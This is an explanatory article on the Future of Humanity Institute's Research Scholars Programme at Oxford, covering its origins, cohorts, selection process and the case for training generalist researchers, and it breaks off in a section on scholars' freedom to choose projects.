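# The Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

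## The programme and the institute that ran it

The Research Scholars Programme was a two-year salaried scheme for early-career researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), part of the University of Oxford. FHI launched it in 2018, opened it to people with no more than a first degree, and let them spend most of their time on work they chose themselves. Nineteen had joined by August 2020. FHI closed in April 2024. Most of the public information about the programme comes from the institute or people it employed: a recruitment page, some short announcements, a couple of online question-and-answer threads, and a history that one of its senior researchers wrote when it closed.

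### FHI and its subjects

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study big-picture questions about the future of civilisation. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, paid for the first three years out of a much larger gift to Oxford. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers, counts three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years and around 40 staff at the peak, just before the pandemic, in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough, an outside writer, interviewed former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* and describes the same expansion, though his magazine, *Asterisk*, takes money from Open Philanthropy, which became FHI's largest funder.

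FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, an odd home for it because, by Ough's account, the institute outgrew the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its first major project, funded by the EU, was on the ethics of human enhancement. From about 2010 the group moved towards catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. In 2011 and 2012 it hired technical researchers to work on AI safety, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend and do not cause disasters. Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to set up a team on AI governance, the rules and institutions under which people develop and use AI. That team eventually became FHI's largest. Another group worked on biosecurity, chiefly pandemics, including man-made ones.

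According to Sandberg, FHI habitually took up topics that other academics had overlooked, showed that progress was possible, drew people in, and moved on once the work could continue without it. An institute that works this way needs staff who can change subject, and Sandberg says FHI started the programme because its job applicants were too narrow.

Much of the research concerned existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. This definition includes a collapse that leaves many people alive but closes off every better future, though not a plague that kills a large part of humanity if civilisation recovers. Sandberg credits Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later led the programme, and the philosopher Toby Ord with refining this wider sense, in which the size of the loss depends on the value people could have expected from the future.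 He also reports that Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used palaeontological evidence to estimate an upper bound on the rate at which natural hazards would drive humanity extinct. Sandberg thinks the result makes a strong case that human-made risks are higher, which fits with FHI's concentration on AI and engineered diseases.

FHI used the name macrostrategy for the study of which present actions matter most for the long-term future, and of how to think about that question. Someone doing macrostrategy would ask, for example, whether a young scientist does more for the next thousand years by developing vaccines or by leaving biology for AI policy. On its recruitment page, *Research Scholars Programme*, the institute said it expected scholars to leave with views on what the future might look like in tens, thousands or billions of years, which technologies were most likely to transform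 the world within decades, and what would most influence all this.

FHI asked scholars for "macrostrategy-driven" work, which did not have to be macrostrategy itself. Scholars had to choose projects by first thinking about long-term consequences, but a project could be a website, a workshop or advice to a government.

Effective altruism, the other idea in the background, is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Ord, who helped found it, pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. He also co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they judge effective. The movement's first concern was poverty in developing countries, but many in it later came to believe that protecting the long-run future is the key moral priority. This position is called longtermism, and Ough counts Bostrom's writing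 among its sources.

The programme shared people, premises and money with the effective altruism movement. Cotton-Barratt had been Director of Research at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which came to share an office with FHI. In May 2020, Open Philanthropy announced grants for hiring future scholars (*Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*), which its Committee for Effective Altruism Support handled. FHI's published selection criteria include curiosity, initiative, and attention to scale and long-term effects, but do not mention the movement.

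### What kind of post it was

In *AMA*, his question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt (2020) described the programme as a way to give junior researchers, "or possible researchers", space to explore or to get deep into something. FHI placed it "somewhere between a research degree, a residency, and a research fellowship". The institute did not explain the comparison, but the terms of the position make its meaning fairly clear.

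The programme resembled a research degree in whom FHI admitted and how it expected them to learn. Applicants did not need significant research experience, and those who had it could apply for a parallel grade, senior research scholar, with much the same functions. Scholars could spend working hours on textbooks and courses and do short projects under a supervisor, and in the second year they took on a major project of three to six months. But FHI did not require a thesis, and scholars did not have to settle on one discipline or carry out the proposals in their applications. FHI warned people who already knew what they wanted to work on in the long term, especially if it lay outside the institute's areas, that they might do better to start on it at once with experts in the field, for instance by taking a PhD.

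The programme resembled an artists' residency, in which the host provides room, time and company, and leaves the resident to work. Scholars had to live in the UK during their contracts, and in normal times FHI expected them in the office for an average of three days a week. It allowed long visits elsewhere to work with collaborators, particularly later in the two years, but did not let scholars do the whole programme remotely. The insistence on presence makes sense given that FHI expected scholars to benefit more from their surroundings than from any formal part of the programme.

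Like a research fellowship, the programme offered a salary and independence. FHI paid scholars according to experience and largely let them set their own priorities. But university research fellows normally have a doctorate, and their employers expect research from them above all. FHI required no specific degree and welcomed applicants heading for policy, grant-making or community-building, provided they would also do some research.

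FHI offered junior people two other ways in, both easily confused with this programme. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* advertised scholarships for DPhil (Oxford's PhD) students starting in 2019–20. These gave up to eight people full funding for a doctorate in an Oxford department, office space at FHI and the chance to take part in the Research Scholars Programme. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Summer Research Fellowship*, each fellow spent six weeks leading a single project, mentored by a more experienced researcher from the programme, and aimed to produce an article or something similar.

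### Who ran it

Cotton-Barratt led the programme from its launch. He has a doctorate in pure mathematics and worked as an academic mathematician before joining the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to a short biography, *Owen Cotton-Barratt*. Asked in 2020 whether the programme had a theory of change, meaning an account of how its activities were supposed to lead to good results, he said he had an implicit one in his head. An important part of it was that he felt fairly sure there was something valuable in this area and wanted to find it by trying. He expected to make the theory explicit as the programme matured, and said he might be too inclined to leave such things unstated.

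Rose Hadshar was project manager by the summer of 2020. She introduced herself in that role in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (Hadshar 2020), which published comments from about eleven of the nineteen scholars, a group she thought was probably not representative. Later that year FHI appointed one of the scholars, Max Daniel, as Research Scholars Project Manager, according to its *Next steps for departing research scholars*, which lists the plans of people finishing the programme that autumn. FHI did not say there whether Daniel would replace Hadshar or work beside her, and Hadshar's mention in August of "other future project managers" fits either. Ough reports that Cotton-Barratt quit FHI in August 2021 but does not name a successor.

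### Cohorts and numbers

The first scholars started in October 2018, according to a comment one of them left under Hadshar's post. In the same discussion, Hadshar said that nine people took up posts in the first intake and ten in the second. She did not date the second intake, but it must have been between October 2018 and August 2020. Her figures exclude a few people who declined offers.

FHI described the people leaving in autumn 2020 as the programme's first graduates, so the two intakes overlapped, and nearly all nineteen scholars may have worked there at the same time. If Sandberg's figure of around 40 staff at the institute's peak includes scholars, as seems likely given their salaried contracts, they could have made up close to half of the staff.

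In August 2020 FHI was advertising around eight more salaried places, with a likely start in spring 2021. Its hiring notice was for a "second cohort", but Hadshar wrote of a third, as did FHI's entry in *EA Organization Updates* (2020), a monthly digest whose editor asked organisations for their news. The entry and the notice match almost word for word apart from the number, so one of them probably contains a slip, unless whoever drafted the notice was counting everyone already hired as a single first cohort. Hadshar's count is the better guide, and it makes the 2020 round the third. Her intakes of nine and ten add up to the nineteen scholars she reported, and the eight new places would have been in addition to those.

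The departures do not match the arrivals either. FHI announced that ten scholars were leaving in autumn 2020, but only nine had started in 2018, so at least one of the ten was not from the first intake. Most likely someone from the second intake left early. FHI told applicants that it would typically be very happy for people to leave part-way through for another opportunity, and it would naturally have announced an early departure together with those of scholars who had finished their two years.

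FHI could also conceivably have counted a doctoral student. It was sponsoring eight DPhil scholars by November 2019, according to *EA Organization Updates* (2019), and the university had offered those students the chance to join in the programme. But the two salaried intakes account for all nineteen people in Hadshar's total, which counts against this explanation. FHI's announcement named eight of the ten leavers, kept the other two anonymous at their request, and gave no start dates, so it does not show who the extra person was.

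If only those ten had left, nine scholars were still in post at the end of 2020. The eight places planned for spring 2021 are harder to count, because they come from an advertisement and the university froze FHI's hiring late in 2020. FHI nevertheless wrote on its recruitment page that it expected to reopen applications in 2021, with a more uncertain timeline than in earlier years, partly because of the pandemic. Hadshar confirmed a total of nineteen scholars while the programme was running, and any larger total depends on how many of the eight arrived.

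## What a generalist researcher is, and the case for training one

A generalist researcher works across disciplines and chooses questions for their importance rather than their fit with one field. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) cared most about how researchers chose their questions. On its recruitment page, it said it wanted to foster the skill of choosing actions for their "all-things-considered effects", including indirect and distant effects as well as intended ones.

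Cotton-Barratt discussed a concrete example in an interview for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance*). Some virologists edit flu viruses to make them spread more easily or cause worse illness, hoping to learn what makes a strain dangerous and help the world prepare for a pandemic. Someone counting all the effects would also ask how likely a modified virus is to escape, whether a hostile group could steal or copy the work, and what else the virologists could have done with their time.

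This sort of judgement is useful well beyond research. In his question-and-answer thread, Cotton-Barratt said effective altruism needed more people who were decent at working out what to do when the possibilities were innumerable. He said the shortage was not mainly of researchers, and that research was only one use for such people. A grant-maker deciding whether to fund a virology laboratory needs the same ability as a student deciding whether to join it.

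That is why FHI asked for "macrostrategy-driven" work and did not insist that every project be research. It hoped many scholars would take jobs in or near its own research areas, and it thought a good grasp of research directions would also help those who went into grant-making or community-building. Ultimately, it hoped the programme would make scholars better at working out which actions are valuable for the long term.

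### How it differed from other kinds of training

Interdisciplinary training teaches people to apply the methods of several fields to a problem, but someone else may have chosen that problem. FHI wanted scholars to choose their own. A scholar who chose one set of related questions and spent two years on it could still be doing what FHI wanted, and FHI told applicants that some scholars did this while others tried many fields.

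A specialist's doctorate starts from a field. The student learns its methods and literature from experts, and examiners from the same field judge whether the thesis adds to it. They do not normally ask whether the student could have chosen a more valuable topic.

Policy training, such as a master's degree in public policy, teaches people how governments make decisions and how to get a proposal adopted. It helps less with deciding which proposals are worth pursuing. A few scholars worked on policy. Answering a question under *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, Hadshar said that most were closer to academic work and that lots were still exploring.

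In AI safety organisations today, "generalist" often means a programme manager, recruiter or chief of staff, who may do no research. FHI's programme did not train people in management.

### The shortage, and the argument from it

Plenty of people applied whenever FHI advertised a post, but Sandberg and his colleagues often felt that the candidates were too narrow, with too little interest in connecting their research to other people's.

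He gives no figures, and he was writing about six years after the event. Oxford's hiring rules may explain part of what he saw. He says the university's administrative structure made it impossible to hire people without a conventional academic background, by which he meant postdocs from elite universities. People usually get such posts by specialising.

Sandberg thought applicants were too narrow, but Cotton-Barratt told Wiblin and Harris about a different obstacle. He said people did not generally take PhDs in FHI's subjects, so newcomers lacked research experience and found it hard to get research jobs. A salaried post that requires no doctorate addresses inexperience directly, but it addresses narrowness only if the scholars stay broad afterwards.

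Neither FHI nor Cotton-Barratt set out the full case for the programme, but their statements imply an argument with four premises:

1. Some important questions fall between disciplines, and specialists neglect them.
2. People can learn to judge which questions to pursue.
3. Ordinary academic training does not teach this judgement.
4. Two years among people who practise it does.

The argument also assumes that topics differ greatly in value. If most respectable topics did about equal good, nobody would gain much by learning to choose among them. *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* reports that in 2020 one scholar was trying to evaluate the claim that a few activities account for most of the good people can do.

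### Questions between disciplines

The flu experiments support the claim that such questions exist. Cotton-Barratt pointed out to Wiblin and Harris that a researcher whose accident kills 500 million people cannot feel 100 million times worse than one whose accident kills five, so personal caution does not grow in proportion to the danger. He proposed that an insurer estimate the expected damage from an experiment and charge the researchers for cover. Expected damage is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-pound pandemic comes to a million pounds. The charge would discourage experiments whose benefits did not outweigh their risks, and an insurer with billions at stake would have a reason to find out which safety measures worked.

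Working this out takes data on laboratory accidents and some knowledge of virology, economics and insurance. No university department is obviously responsible for it. But Cotton-Barratt also reached the limits of his own knowledge. When Wiblin asked how victims in other countries would claim, he replied that this was a matter of international law and outside his expertise. He also said that existing estimates of the risk differed by a few orders of magnitude. A generalist could frame the question and sketch an answer, but putting the scheme into practice would take lawyers, actuaries and virologists.

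So the existence of neglected questions does not show that generalists should work on them. A team of specialists might do as well, if they were willing to talk to each other. *Thoughts on doing good through non standard EA career*, for example, argues that the people working on biological risks need at least a few colleagues with expertise in anthropology. A clever newcomer with two years to read widely would be a poor substitute. Sandberg, though, complained about specialists who had expertise but did not want to connect it to anything else, and adding more of them would not have helped him.

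People in policy work need more than knowledge. *The career and the community* expresses excitement about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, largely because Jason Matheny and his team had excellent networks and credentials and knew how US politics worked, which seemed as important as their skills. Practice in choosing questions doesn't directly provide any of these advantages. A position at Oxford might provide some. One commenter under Hadshar's post, who worked with several scholars, predicted that the programme would look prestigious on a CV, especially for people going into policy or academic work outside effective altruism.

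Forethought, a small group based mainly in Oxford, offers more recent evidence. It studies how to navigate the transition to very advanced AI, and its outside collaborators include Cotton-Barratt, Ord and Lukas Finnveden, a former scholar. In MATS's *Forethought*, a 2026 notice offering mentorship through the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, its staff call themselves generalists from lots of different backgrounds. Yet Lizka, in the discussion under *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, observed that colleagues tended to know more about analytic philosophy and generalist research than about machine learning, physics or hands-on policy. One colleague hoped for applicants with experience in law, physics or political science, and another saw a gap in detailed empirical work. These comments suggest that a group made up mostly of generalists runs short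 of specialist expertise, though they do not show that Forethought was wrong to start with generalists, since recruiters ask for what they lack.

### Learning to judge without feedback

People usually improve their judgement by finding out when they were wrong. Someone who chooses a project for its effects over the next thousand years will not live to see whether they chose well. In his 2018 interview, Cotton-Barratt said that in AI safety, then a young field without settled methods, it was easy for people to think they had solved something when they had not.

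In *Macrostrategy research*, a career review for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) defines "research taste" as the ability to notice which questions matter, which is close to what FHI wanted to train. Qureshi warns that macrostrategy researchers often cannot check their conclusions against reality and will not always find anyone more experienced to ask. Qureshi advises considering a job in AI governance or technical AI safety first, because the topics are more concrete and the feedback is better. FHI's programme instead let people start with the broad questions.

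A research fellow at Forethought said, after about six weeks there, that they sometimes missed the quicker feedback of empirical research. One FHI scholar had found that they could tell for certain in mathematics whether a proof was valid, but had no comparable test for their work at FHI.

FHI relied instead on criticism from colleagues, who can catch a wrong number or an ignored cost but are unlikely to catch a mistake they all make. The same Forethought fellow worried that the group was a bit of an echo chamber, whose members held unusual and highly correlated views about the future. Lizka wanted the views to be less alike. A colleague replied that deference did not explain most of the similarity, and another thought that sharing basic assumptions made working together easier. Both may be right, but a trainee in such a group would find it hard to tell whether she was getting better at judging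 importance or just coming to agree with everyone else.

FHI may also have mostly found people who already had good judgement, and done little to develop it. Sandberg quotes a member of the institute who thought its success depended on having the right, rare people and a particular intellectual culture. If the people mattered most, the two years gave scholars room to use the judgement they arrived with.

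Cotton-Barratt's career is some evidence that people can learn at least part of it. He chose problems in pure mathematics because they fascinated him, and began to ask which topics were important only after talking to people at FHI around the end of his doctorate. But learning to answer that question well is much harder than learning to ask it, and there is little evidence that anyone can teach people to answer it well.

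### What universities and FHI could teach

The strongest argument against going straight into a doctorate is about timing. Cotton-Barratt told Wiblin and Harris that he knew a lot of people who did PhDs, many of them because that is what future researchers do, and then realised they did not want to work on the subject. He also said that academic employers often judge people by how much they have done since their PhD, so taking time to think about topics does less harm to an academic career before the doctorate than after it.

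But in the same interview, he said that talented students who arrive with a view about what is valuable can quite likely find a supervisor for it. So a doctorate leaves room for the kind of judgement FHI wanted, even if nobody teaches it. Universities also teach habits a generalist needs. In his 2020 thread, Cotton-Barratt said academic competition makes people investigate an idea thoroughly and find the clearest way to put it, though he thought it also discourages them from sharing early ideas. When asked how the programme might turn out to have had no impact, he suggested that scholars might have done more without it, perhaps because normal academic pressures are surprisingly good for motivation.

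FHI could offer scholars the company of people who already chose their work by its long-term importance. Cotton-Barratt thought that mentors pass on intuitions about what is important, and that people would struggle to learn these properly outside effective altruism. A researcher at Forethought similarly describes learning a lot of tacit knowledge from senior colleagues, in a job that does not teach well-defined skills as a PhD would. It seems plausible that two years in such company changes how people choose projects, but the problem of feedback makes it hard to tell whether they choose better ones.

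FHI was less able to teach scholars their own subjects. One of the few philosophers on the programme told Hadshar that they sometimes felt academically isolated and would have liked more senior people who could give guidance in their subject. A scholar with a different specialism sometimes felt the same, and expected this to be common among people who came hoping to study a narrow subject in depth. Sandberg reports that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. That would help to explain the lack of senior guidance in subjects other than philosophy, but not the philosopher's complaint.

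Cotton-Barratt did not expect the programme to teach specialist knowledge. He thought people learned that better by working with top experts, and that a solid fraction of effective altruists should spend part of their careers outside the movement's organisations. Several scholars had already worked elsewhere, and he saw the programme as a complement to that experience. Calling it a complement is a more modest claim than the four premises suggest, and easier to defend. It also means the programme was a riskier choice for someone with no expertise yet and no plan to get any.

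### A biologist's choice

A 22-year-old biologist who has just finished her first degree might have an offer of a four-year doctorate in a vaccine laboratory. She could have applied to the programme instead, because FHI named biology among the subjects it considered relevant.

FHI expected people to get a lot out of the programme if they had many ideas and were unsure which to pursue, were interested in several research areas or in macrostrategy itself, wanted to explore before committing to something like a PhD topic, or were excited to join a group of people curious about similar things. It expected the programme to be a poor fit for people who had a clear long-term aim, preferred detailed management, or had a better opportunity elsewhere.

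Someone who is sure she wants to develop vaccines would do better to train in a laboratory, going by FHI's advice to people with a settled aim. Biosecurity was one of FHI's research areas, but the institute was part of a philosophy faculty, where she could not learn laboratory work.

A researcher torn between vaccines, disease surveillance and the regulation of dangerous experiments looks much more like the person FHI had in mind. The main drawback for her is a two-year delay. If her career will last 40 years and the programme's only benefit is a better choice of topic, it has to raise the expected value of the remaining 38 years by a little over 5 per cent to make up for the delay. If there is a one-in-four chance that she changes topic, the new one has to be about a fifth more valuable than the old. That does not sound like much if topics differ as widely as many effective altruists believe,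 though she would have trouble telling whether a topic was a fifth better.

She would probably still need the doctorate. One participant in Cotton-Barratt's thread hesitated to recommend the programme to life scientists considering a PhD, because employers in biotechnology seemed to care more about credentials than employers in FHI's other fields. Cotton-Barratt broadly agreed, but said he was no expert on biosecurity careers. He thought the programme could be a reasonable step before a PhD, particularly if it led someone to a thesis closer to what she eventually cared about, and that it might suit some people after one.

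FHI said it might allow someone to do the programme and a degree at the same time in unusual circumstances, depending on how closely the degree matched her work on the programme and on her university's rules. Cassidy Nelson, a scholar who wrote about engineered pathogens, finished the programme in 2020. According to FHI's announcement that year, she was already acting co-lead of its biotechnology team and planned to stay in that post while completing her DPhil.

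## How scholars were selected

Applicants in 2020 had about a month to apply. Applications were open by 11 August, when Hadshar wrote about them on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Cotton-Barratt gave 13 September as the last full day to apply. The Future of Humanity Institute divided the process into four steps: choosing a grade, a written application, a trial task and an interview.

### The process in 2020

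The choice of grade depended mostly on experience. FHI intended the junior grade for people who had a first degree or were finishing one, but people with a master's or part-way through a doctorate could also apply for it. The senior grade was for people with a PhD, or with a technical master's and some further research. Anyone in doubt could apply for both.

Applicants had to submit a CV, a covering letter addressing the selection criteria, and a research statement of 1,000 to 1,500 words that ended with the names of two referees. FHI planned to announce its longlist in the week beginning 14 September, only a few days after the deadline. Longlisted applicants had until 28 September to return a trial task, while FHI took up their references. Interviews were scheduled for 6 to 8 October, in person or remotely.

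FHI did not describe the 2020 trial task to applicants in advance, but an earlier job notice, *Senior Research Scholar*, had given some idea of a previous one. The notice says the longlist would be announced on Friday 22 February, which fits 2019 and therefore the second intake. Longlisted applicants had to complete a short piece of analysis in two to four hours. Such a task shows how people handle a problem they did not choose, which the research statement could not show.

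For the written part of the application, FHI asked senior applicants in 2019 for three project ideas in no more than 1,200 words. In 2020 it asked for two, and replaced the third with a list of questions and a list of possible projects. It kept the instructions for describing each project almost word for word. Presumably the committee had found the descriptions useful and wanted to see more of the thinking that led to them.

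### The criteria

In 2020, FHI gave three criteria for selecting scholars. The first was being sharp and curious, which FHI said probably described people who read papers in a range of disciplines for fun, or who dive into a field because it seems confusing or wrong. The second was attention to scope and long-term impact, helped by a habit of thinking in numbers, such as noticing that a disease killing a million people a year is a hundred times worse than one killing ten thousand, even if both feel terrible. The third was initiative, which meant trying things instead of freezing when there were too many options, and fixing problems without waiting for instructions.

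None of these is a qualification, whereas the 2019 notice required a master's degree in a technical field and some experience of publications or presentations. It also listed a PhD, a strong publication record and deep familiarity with FHI's interests as desirable. The difference is weak evidence that FHI moved away from credentials, because the 2019 text is a formal university job description for the senior grade, whereas the 2020 page is an informal introduction to both grades. FHI may have used a similar job description again.

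FHI expected most of the research scholars it accepted to have a technical background, and thought that important skills come with one, but it called the requirement soft and said that historians and social scientists might be a good fit. Its 2020 list of technical subjects included economics and analytic philosophy as well as mathematics and physics, and the 2019 list also included political science. Applicants did not need a first-class degree, though FHI warned that their chances might be a bit lower without one.

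### The research statement

In a conventional research proposal, the applicant describes one project, relates it to a field's literature and defends a method. Readers learn little about what else the applicant considered or whether a supervisor suggested the topic. They could learn more about both from FHI's statement.

In part A, applicants had about 250 words to list concrete questions they were curious about. FHI wanted questions that applicants felt some pull to pursue, with definite answers they did not know but could imagine finding over months or years. The list could show what people wonder about when nobody has set them a topic, and whether they can turn a vague interest into an answerable question. For example, someone with a vague interest in whether AI will be dangerous might ask how often aviation regulators have tightened a rule before an accident forced them to.

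Part B was an equally long list of concrete projects that might be valuable for the world, whether or not they were research. The committee could compare it with part A to see whether an applicant distinguished between interesting and useful projects. In a conventional proposal, an applicant couldn't suggest that running a conference or writing software might be the best use of two years.

Part C took up more than half of the statement. Applicants described two projects in about 350 words each, explaining why each was valuable, how they would do it and what concerned them most. FHI preferred the two ideas to be rather different. It said that the ideas did not have to be polished and that nobody would have to carry them out, so applicants had less reason to hide problems than people applying for grants, who usually discuss risks to reassure the funder that they have them under control.

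The format was a poor test of initiative, because listing things one might do is much easier than starting one. The CV and referees were probably better evidence of initiative. The format also favoured applicants who already knew which questions people at FHI thought important.

### One scholar's statement

Michael Aird made his statement public. *A central directory for open research questions* (Aird, 2020) lists it under his name with the year 2020, and the statement's layout follows that year's instructions. According to MATS's short biography, *Michael Aird*, he became a scholar, so FHI seems to have filled at least one of the eight places it advertised in that round. His appointment does not show what the committee thought of the statement, which was only part of the evidence it had.

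His seven questions included what makes stable totalitarianism (a dictatorship that could last indefinitely) more likely, what anyone can already predict about space colonisation, and whether changes in the balance between attack and defence explain past declines in armed conflict. He also asked how to stop anyone defecting from a "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would take its time to decide what future it wants. The question that best fits FHI's instructions is whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones, because a researcher could collect forecasts and check. A few months is probably too short to settle his question about which form of world government would be best for the long-term future.

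Several of the projects in part B would have helped other people do research. Aird offered to assist senior researchers and said he was as happy helping others to have an impact as having one himself. He also suggested forecasting tournaments for staff and an internal donation lottery through which scholars could practise grant-making, though he acknowledged that he did not know what FHI already had planned.

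For his first full project, Aird proposed to model how likely civilisation is to recover from different kinds of collapse. He would classify the causes of collapse and the types of recovery, build a rough model in Guesstimate (a spreadsheet tool for uncertain quantities), estimate the inputs and revise the model after feedback. Some people think preventing collapse should be a top priority, while others think recovery is too likely for that. Aird argued that this disagreement may affect where a lot of money and talent goes.

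The second project was about whether moral concern for one kind of being spreads to others. Some longtermists support work against factory farming because they think people who come to care about farm animals will later be more willing to care about other beings, such as conscious machines. Aird called this argument plausible but speculative. He proposed to test whether concern spreads in this way, using surveys, experiments and historical cases.

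Hadshar gave two examples of mistakes that had kept otherwise qualified applicants from getting a place. Some had described the value of their ideas too narrowly and not discussed long-term value. Others had seemed overconfident, neglecting uncertainties and likely obstacles. An applicant shared Hadshar's answer, with her agreement, under *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like*. The applicant had asked on 28 August, before the 2020 round closed, about past rejections, so the examples probably come from earlier rounds.

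Aird made neither mistake. He connected both projects to decisions about the long-term future and listed eleven concerns about them, including that someone with a different background should perhaps do the first. FHI had asked for concerns, so the number means little, and their quality varies. Both lists begin with the worry that someone else is already doing the work, which almost any applicant could have written. But he also thought about how his own method could mislead him. He saw that moral concern might spread to other beings only once factory farming had ended, in which case his study would find nothing even if the argument was correct.

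### How many got in

The first round drew about 150 applications, and nine people (6 per cent) started the programme. The second drew about 250, and ten people (4 per cent) started. Hadshar gave these numbers in the discussion under her post. Cotton-Barratt added that a few people had declined offers, so the proportion who received one was a little higher.

These rates are low, though the institute's shorter summer fellowship was not much easier to get into, with 27 places for about 300 applicants. An acceptance rate also depends on who applies. Hadshar declined to say how impressive the successful applicants' backgrounds and ideas were, because she thought the question was hard to answer without a lot of detail. She also did not say how many people reached the longlist or the interview, so her figures do not show which stage eliminated most applicants.

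### Strangers and acquaintances

Most of the scholars seem to have had little or no contact with the selection committee before they applied, even though the institute was small and had close ties to a social movement. In the same discussion, Cotton-Barratt said he thought that just under half of the successful applicants had been unknown to everyone on the committee, and that about half of the rest had spoken to him once. He gave these proportions from memory and said he had not checked them carefully. For nineteen scholars, they work out to roughly nine whom nobody on the committee knew, five who had spoken to him once, and five whom the committee knew better.

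Scholars in the last group, those known "better", were not necessarily known well. Cotton-Barratt put Max Daniel in this group, and Daniel recalled three to five conversations with him before the interview, the first in 2017. Daniel had also exchanged a few brief messages with another committee member and applied to an organisation that person ran.

Daniel was surprised by how few of his colleagues he knew. He had worked for an effective altruism organisation in Berlin since 2016 and had been to several of the movement's conferences, but he had met only two of the other eight people in the first intake, both briefly at events. He had heard of two more and had never heard of the other four. This is fairly good evidence that the first intake was not a group of friends, though he thought he was less well connected than people at the main English-speaking organisations.

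Both accounts are less informative because Cotton-Barratt did not say how many of the applicants the committee knew. If it knew 40 of the 400, about ten of those 40 got in, or one in four, compared with nine of the other 360, or one in 40. A stranger's chance of getting in would then have been much lower than the overall rate suggests. The gap would not prove favouritism, because people who had sought out a conversation with Cotton-Barratt were probably keener and better informed than most.

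Applicants the committee had never met could still belong to its intellectual circle. FHI advertised through Oxford's recruitment system, where anyone could apply, but it also reached people through the movement's own channels. *FHI Research Scholars Programme*, a 2018 post on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, recommended the first round to long-time readers and said that many of the site's core ideas had come from FHI. It included a blurb in which Cotton-Barratt invited people to apply if they found certain questions compelling, such as what humanity might achieve over millions of years or how the existence of intelligent aliens would affect us. One reader replied that organisations working on existential risk rarely answered messages, and expected an application to be a waste of time.

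Being active on these forums probably helped. In *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum* (2021), Aird reports that his writing there and his independent research had made him better known among effective altruists and seemed to have advanced his career, partly by showing his abilities.

The statements suggest that applicants drew on a shared set of ideas. *Retrospective On My 2020 FHI Research Scholar Application* includes the statement of another person who applied in September 2020, but doesn't say whether they got in. They focused much more on AI than Aird did, but both applicants asked whether good forecasters stay accurate over different time horizons, and both assumed the reader would know about longtermism. Two statements are a tiny sample, but FHI marked people down for failing to discuss long-term value, and those who had read about it for years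 would have found it easier to discuss than an equally able historian who came across the job notice by chance.

At least one scholar told Hadshar that it took some time to get used to the programme's "extremely consequentialist flavour", meaning that everything was judged by its results. Overall, the selectors seem to have been fairly open to people they did not know, but less so to people who did not share their outlook.

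### Predicting who will do good research

FHI was trying to identify people with little or no track record who would later do valuable work. The closest evidence on how well anyone can do this comes from AI safety. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, LawrenceC (2023) argued that rejected applicants take rejection too seriously, and included some ratings from a senior researcher who wished to remain anonymous.

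The researcher listed 60 people they had met before 2021 who were junior and already motivated by AI safety. For each person, the researcher guessed what score out of ten they would have given at the time for how promising the person seemed, then gave a current score, often after looking up what the person had done since. The average score changed by 0.05 points, so the researcher had not been too generous or too harsh overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a third of the people's scores rose or fell by more than that, on a scale where most scores were between five and eight.

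People the researcher first rated highest mostly stayed promising or slipped a little, while later ratings of those who started low varied more and tended to rise. This is expected whenever a rating is partly luck, since the highest ratings are more likely to include good luck and the lowest bad luck. The two people the researcher now rated highest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher concluded that they themselves were pretty bad at identifying great people from one early meeting.

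This is weak evidence about FHI. The ratings come from one researcher, who reconstructed the first scores years later, already knowing how people had turned out. That probably brought the two sets of scores closer together and made the original judgements look better than they were. But the researcher judged people from a meeting, whereas FHI had a statement, a task, references and an interview.

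More information about applicants helps, but less than one might hope. Beth Barnes, who ran a project on evaluating AI systems, told LawrenceC that she felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. She wanted to know how fast people would improve, but the trials mainly showed what they could already do. The results also depended on how much attention she had given each person. LawrenceC's post relies heavily on examples of successful researchers who had once failed or been rejected, and such examples are unlikely to include people who were rightly rejected. Barnes's point does not depend on those examples, and it applies directly to a programme meant to develop people.

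He also thought that research taste is especially hard to assess in newcomers, because almost everyone starts with poorly thought-out ideas and gets better with practice. The second applicant, for example, later called several of the questions in their own statement too broad, and said that one would probably take an entire field's worth of effort. They thought one of their two main projects was bad, because it addressed a part of a disagreement that did not matter much. They still liked the other, which was to test whether researchers understand a neural network by asking them to build a similar one by hand. A committee could have rightly marked the statement down for its broad questions, but it could not have known how soon the applicant would see the problem.

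At these acceptance rates, even a fairly good selection process would miss most of the best people. Suppose that FHI's ratings of 250 applicants had a correlation of 0.5 with their later ability as researchers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. If both followed a bell curve, the ten people chosen would on average be better than about 86 per cent of the applicants, but only about two of them would be among the ten best. The person ranked eleventh would differ very little from the one ranked tenth, so people who narrowly missed a place could serve as a comparison group for those who got one.

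## Freedom to choose projects, and what scholars did with it

Once selected, scholars could drop the projects in their research statements and choose others. Those who described the programme in 2020 valued this freedom highly, but several found it hard to use.

### Four kinds of freedom

Researchers can have freedom over their topic, their methods, the form of their output and their use of time, and someone free in one of these may be closely controlled in another. A doctoral student in economics may choose her own topic, but she has to use methods her examiners accept and turn the results into a thesis. A government analyst may be able to use any method that works, but ministers choose the questions.

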